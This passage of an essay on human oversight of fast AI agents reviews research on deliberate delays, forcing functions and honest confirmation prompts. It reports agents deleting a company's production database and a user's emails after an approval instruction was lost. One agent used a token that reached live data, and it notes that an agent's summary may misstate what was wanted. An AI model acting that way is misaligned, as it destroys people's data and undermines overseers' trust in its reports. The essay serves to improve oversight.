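A supporter of fast agents can reply that nobody should depend on a stop button. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it at any speed. Tom's Hardware reports that Crane blamed Railway's design more than he blamed the agent. He called for stricter confirmations, access tokens that cover only specified tasks, better backups, simpler recovery and firmer limits on agents. None of these would require a person to react within seconds.

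Such limits cap the damage. With hourly backups stored somewhere the agent can't reach, a deletion loses at most about an hour of data, whether it takes 9 seconds or 9 minutes. If an email service let an agent delete only 20 messages before asking for confirmation, the owner could lose no more than 20, however late she noticed. Keeping deleted data for two days would give people two days to react, so the agent's speed would hardly matter.

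Software has to enforce the limit, though. Yue had set one in advance by telling the agent to wait for her approval, but the instruction was only in the conversation, and compaction removed it. After the incident, the agent wrote her rule into a memory file that survives compaction. That is safer, but the model can still fail to follow it. Giving the agent permission to read email but not delete it would have protected her inbox even without the instruction.

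The limit also has to cover whatever needs protecting. Krebs on Security (2026) reports advice from the technology editor James Wilson to run agents like OpenClaw inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one, on an isolated network with strict firewall rules. This would protect the files on a laptop, but it would not have protected Yue's email if she had given the agent the same access to her account from inside the virtual machine.

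People can believe they have limits on an agent when they don't, as happened at PocketOS. It had recent backups, but Railway stored them on the volume that the agent deleted. It also had a separate testing environment, but the agent found a token that worked on live data too. An engineer could have discovered both problems beforehand by trying to restore a backup and checking what each token allowed. Such preparation depends on foresight rather than quick reactions. People can fail at that too, but they can do it calmly and ask a colleague to check their work.

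Confirmation prompts still need someone's attention, and approval fatigue can make them less effective. A prompt is more likely to be read carefully if it appears only before an irreversible step and identifies the data at risk. An organisation may also want to enforce the most important prompts at the database or cloud host, where neither the agent nor a hurried developer can disable them.

Restrictions also make an agent less useful. Krebs on Security notes that OpenClaw is most useful with complete access to a person's digital life, which also makes it dangerous. Even an agent with narrow permissions can do some harm. An agent allowed to send email can send the wrong message, and if it reveals a password, restoring a backup won't make the password secret again. An agent allowed to edit code can introduce a security flaw without breaking any rule. A stop button is little help there either,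 because the edit looks like any other until somebody reads it.

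## Does deliberate delay improve oversight?

Some researchers have tried to make people think harder before they accept an AI's output. The simplest method is to make them wait. Waiting helped in several experiments, but the results depend on what people can see and do while they wait. The main experiments also used short judgement tasks, not code.

Designers can intervene at three points:

- They can delay the AI's answer. With only the problem in front of her, a person may form her own view and then check the answer against it.
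- They can delay the person's decision, by showing the answer but blocking the button that accepts it for some seconds. The pause prevents a snap judgement and gives her time to look for faults.
- They can require her own judgement before showing the AI's. She then has a starting point other than the AI's answer, and a disagreement gives her a reason to look closer.

Psychologists call such designs cognitive forcing functions. Doctors' checklists and diagnostic time-outs are older examples. The theory behind them is that people seldom assess each piece of advice separately, and instead form a general impression of the adviser's competence, then follow or ignore the advice out of habit.

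### Waiting for the answer

*A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) reports a series of online and in-person studies in which people made simple visual judgements with an algorithm's advice. The researchers varied the algorithm's speed between participants. People followed a good algorithm more when it was slow, and a bad one somewhat less.

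This result is encouraging for oversight because a delay that only made people suspicious would have reduced their reliance on good and bad algorithms alike. Efendić and colleagues found that people trusted a slow algorithm less, but their participants only read about the wait, so they had no extra time to think. In interviews, Park's participants said they had often used the wait to reflect on the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

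A developer waiting for an agent may not be able to form their own answer first. People can estimate something in a picture within seconds and compare their figure with the algorithm's, but nobody can work out a 900-word code change that quickly. A developer could still use the wait to read the file that the agent is about to edit.

Delay can also discourage people from looking at the advice. In a conference abstract, *Is it auto or manual?*, people judged the movement of dots on a screen, and advice loaded automatically after 1.8 or 2.8 seconds. They examined the advice and disagreed with it more often when the delay was shorter. The longer delay probably led some people to answer without the advice, much as students in the block-copying puzzles looked at the target less when they had to wait for it.

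### A 30-second wait in a nutrition task

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) used the same task to test delaying the AI's answer and requiring people to give their own answer first. They analysed data from 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

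In the wait design, people saw a message saying that the AI was processing the image, and its suggestion appeared after 30 seconds. In another design, they answered first and could then change their answer. In a third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups either had no AI or saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The table shows how people chose the ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong.

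| Choice when the AI was wrong | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Three forcing designs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| The AI's wrong ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Another wrong ingredient | Not applicable | 27% | 26% |

The fall in over-reliance from 64% to 48% is for the three forcing designs combined, and Buçinca and colleagues give no separate figure for the 30-second wait. They found no significant differences among the three, but the number of decisions they analysed implies that only about 44 people used each design and that each person saw three wrong suggestions. The wait could therefore have been noticeably better or worse than the average. For the complete decision, which included choosing a replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

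The forcing designs didn't raise overall accuracy. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with them, compared with 56% when the suggestion appeared at once. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so people must have done slightly worse when it was right, with about 67% correct instead of 72%. At these rates, the forcing designs increase the total number of correct answers only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. A coding agent may be wrong less often than that on small edits, although missing one serious fault can do more harm than rejecting several good changes.

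Experiments of this kind often use an AI that makes many mistakes. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins criticises a study that gave people between 10 and 25 seconds for each decision. The researchers reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions, which reduced its accuracy to 58%. Collins is reluctant to call people biased for following advice designed to deceive them. The high error rates also make caution look more useful than it would be with a more accurate system.

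People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also rated their trust (3.72 against 3.91) and their willingness to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) slightly lower, but chance could explain both differences. Across all the designs, people were best at resisting wrong advice when they used the ones they trusted and liked least.

The benefits were also uneven. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, over-reliance fell from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, which wasn't statistically significant. The group that benefited more also trusted and liked the forcing designs less. If developers are similar, the ones who benefit most from a delay may be the first to turn it off.

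### Ten seconds before or after the answer

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) inserted pauses only when a person's trust was very low or very high. Each participant answered 30 two-option science questions. For each question, they gave an initial answer, saw the AI's choice and stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. After learning which option was correct, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right 71% of the time, and each condition had about 30 participants.

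When their trust in the AI was below 5, some participants saw the message "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the AI's answer. The researchers hoped the delay would stop people from dismissing good advice. The delay did little to reduce inappropriate reliance (following wrong advice or rejecting correct advice) and didn't improve accuracy.

When a person's trust was above 8, the software showed the answer, asked them to consider it carefully and blocked the final decision for 10 seconds. This pause reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. The paper's headline figures come from its tests of written explanations, not the pauses. Those tests reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%.

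The experiment gave the earlier pause to people who trusted the AI too little and the later one to people who trusted it too much, so it can't show that a pause works after an answer but not before it. To compare the positions, researchers would have to give both pauses to people with the same level of trust. Every participant also had to answer the question before seeing the AI's choice, so the later pause was added to a design that already required independent judgement, which code review seldom does.

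Srinivasan and Thomason found that explanations of why the AI might be wrong were less useful when people saw them every time than when they saw them only at moments of high trust. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse with constant explanations than with none. The study didn't test a pause on every question, but a pause on every edit might lose its effect in the same way, as people learn to wait it out.

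Pausing only when trust is high requires a way to detect high trust. The participants rated their trust after every question, but asking developers to do this would itself interrupt them. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of answers, but their methods scored no better than 0.5 at detecting high or low trust, on a measure where 1 is perfect.

### Does more time mean more checking?

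In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimate the contents of two photographed jars of chickpeas or jellybeans. People answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw plain advice. The others saw it with a disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted in red, or with the final answer left for them to work out. None of these changes was a timed delay, but some made people spend longer on the advice.

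The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

| Version of the advice | Followed unhelpful advice | Followed helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 66% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 71% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 52% |
| Answer left out | 37% | 58% |

People spent the longest on advice that left out the answer. On the jars, they spent nearly twice as long with it, relative to the time for their first answer, as people who saw plain advice. But some of that time went on working out what the AI was recommending. People spent only a little longer on advice with the disclaimer than on plain advice, yet the disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the balance between good and bad reliance. That improvement appeared only on the logic questions, and with so many comparisons it may not hold up in another study.

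People who take longer can even be more accepting of what an AI tells them. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people who took longer after seeing an AI's recommendation tended to change their stated beliefs more, though it cautions that making a large change itself takes time. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), long pauses before writing to the chatbot appeared only in groups of heavily over-reliant users, nine people in all. The paper suggests that these users had doubts and asked about them, but that further conversation may have persuaded them. Recording how long a developer keeps an edit open therefore can't show that she has checked it.

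### Slower text on the screen

Suppliers could also make text appear more slowly. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied a French government website where people ask two anonymous AI models a question and vote for the better answer. When a model had answered the same opening question before, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which visitors watched being written, or showed a stored one almost instantly.

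The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when visitors watched it appear and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also called it incorrect more often when it appeared at once. Watching the text appear thus improved people's opinion of it, even though the words were identical. Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jin and Gong, in which people accepted AI text more readily when it appeared word by word than line by line. The difference was smaller when people needed to understand the content.

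These results suggest that pacing an agent's text would make people more willing to accept it. People might read more critically when a very fast coding agent fills the screen with text in about a second. But the website showed the instant answer beside one that was usually still appearing, which may have made the instant one look like a stock reply. Developers normally see only one answer, so they may not react the same way. The votes also don't measure how carefully people read the answers.

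Chen and colleagues also examined 324,029 conversations in which congestion at the model suppliers had changed the response time. Slower answers didn't get detectably more votes. Each doubling of the wait for the first exchange reduced the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points, and most of the drop came in the slowest fifth of waits. Follow-up questions are one way to test an answer, so delaying every reply could reduce the checking it is meant to encourage.

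### Would a pause help with a coding agent?

A short pause may suit a command better than a long edit. Someone reading 240 words a minute gets through 40 words in 10 seconds. That is more than enough for the 17-word comment about trashing old emails, but it covers only about 4% of the 900 words in the invented example. To allow time to read that whole change, the accept button would have to be blocked for nearly four minutes. Few developers would tolerate that, and it would not make them read the change.

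Developers can also leave during a delay, as people in Pu and colleagues' study often did. Srinivasan and Thomason told participants not to change tabs and showed them a warning if they did, so their pause worked on people who were kept at the task with the answer in front of them. A developer waiting for a slowed agent has no answer to examine until the output arrives.

Deliberate delay also reduces the time saved by using a faster agent. Adding 10 seconds to the hypothetical 9.2-second turn makes it 19.2 seconds, still shorter than the original 28. Adding the 30 seconds from the nutrition experiment makes it 39.2, so a developer who paid for a faster agent would wait longer than before.

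The best argument for slowing agents down comes from the older puzzle experiments, in which lockouts made people plan more. But that planning improved the players' own moves, whereas oversight requires checking an agent's work. A developer who uses the wait to write a better request may get fewer faulty edits but still miss the ones that remain.

### Telling people that the AI is thinking

The "AI is thinking" message was false because no extra reasoning took place, and so was the message in the nutrition experiment, where the suggestions came from a prepared table. Researchers can explain the deception to participants afterwards, but a product's users might never find out.

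Companies also have a commercial reason to add delays. Chen and colleagues describe Buell and Norton's experiments with simulated travel and dating websites, in which people valued identical results more when they had watched a display of the site working. The number of sources the site actually searched made no difference. The blog post *Slower by Design* reports that the bank Wells Fargo slowed the eye scanner in its app because customers didn't otherwise realise it had worked.

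A delay that reassures someone about a successful eye scan does little harm. A false message about reasoning is worse because it gives people false evidence of quality. If they believe it, they may have less reason to check the answer, which defeats the purpose of a safety delay. Srinivasan and Thomason oppose misrepresenting an AI's beliefs to manipulate users, but their thinking message comes close to doing so.

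The evidence so far doesn't justify using a false message to explain a delay. Such a message could be defended if it prevented serious mistakes and nothing honest worked as well, but the pause that helped in *Adjust for Trust* simply asked people to consider the advice. A coding tool could likewise say that it has finished and that the accept button will work in 10 seconds.

Even an honest delay takes people's time, and it can do harm when speed matters, such as when an engineer is restoring a failed service. In *Decision Time*, Susser distinguishes how long an automated decision takes from when it happens, how often it happens and how people experience its speed. A designer who wants more careful decisions can therefore change when and how often people have to decide, without slowing the whole system.

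### Where should a pause go?

Park and colleagues argue that a word processor should respond quickly, but slowing an algorithm may be worthwhile when it advises on decisions as important as parole. Buçinca and colleagues favour using forcing designs only in the small share of cases where they're likely to improve the decision. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends friction, such as an extra click, at critical decision points.

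Pausing selectively adds far less delay. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and 20 are irreversible, a 10-second pause before every action adds about 2 hours and 47 minutes, while pausing only before the irreversible ones adds 3 minutes and 20 seconds. However, someone has to recognise the critical actions in advance, which PocketOS had failed to do.

Showing a plan before execution lets people decide before anything has gone wrong. Developers seem to use that opportunity, since they often stopped Claude Code at a finished plan. But those usage records have no comparison group, so we can't tell from them whether the finished code had fewer faults. Requiring a plan may also achieve little by itself, as happened with the eight-puzzle.

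Before showing the plan, a tool could ask the developer to list the files she expects it to change or to write a test that the result should pass. This would take much less time than writing the code herself, and any mismatch would show her where to look. Answering first reduced over-reliance in the alien-medicine puzzles, but it is unknown whether listing files would have a similar effect.

Agents can also group related changes and present them with a summary. Suppose a developer needs 20 seconds to recall the task each time she returns to it and 15 seconds to read each of 12 small edits. Reading the edits in separate sittings takes 7 minutes, while reading them together takes 3 minutes and 50 seconds, including 30 seconds for the summary.

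| Design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Wait before every answer | Experiments on visual judgements, plus a pooled result from the nutrition task |
| Pause after the answer when trust is high | One experiment with science questions |
| Pause only before consequential steps | Recommended, but not tested in the experiments above |
| Plan shown before execution | Usage records from coding agents |
| Grouped changes with a summary | Not tested in the experiments above |

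Grouping the 12 edits saves time, but if the first rests on a misunderstanding, the agent may build the other 11 on it before anyone looks. The agent also writes the summary, where it will probably describe the misunderstanding as what the developer wanted.
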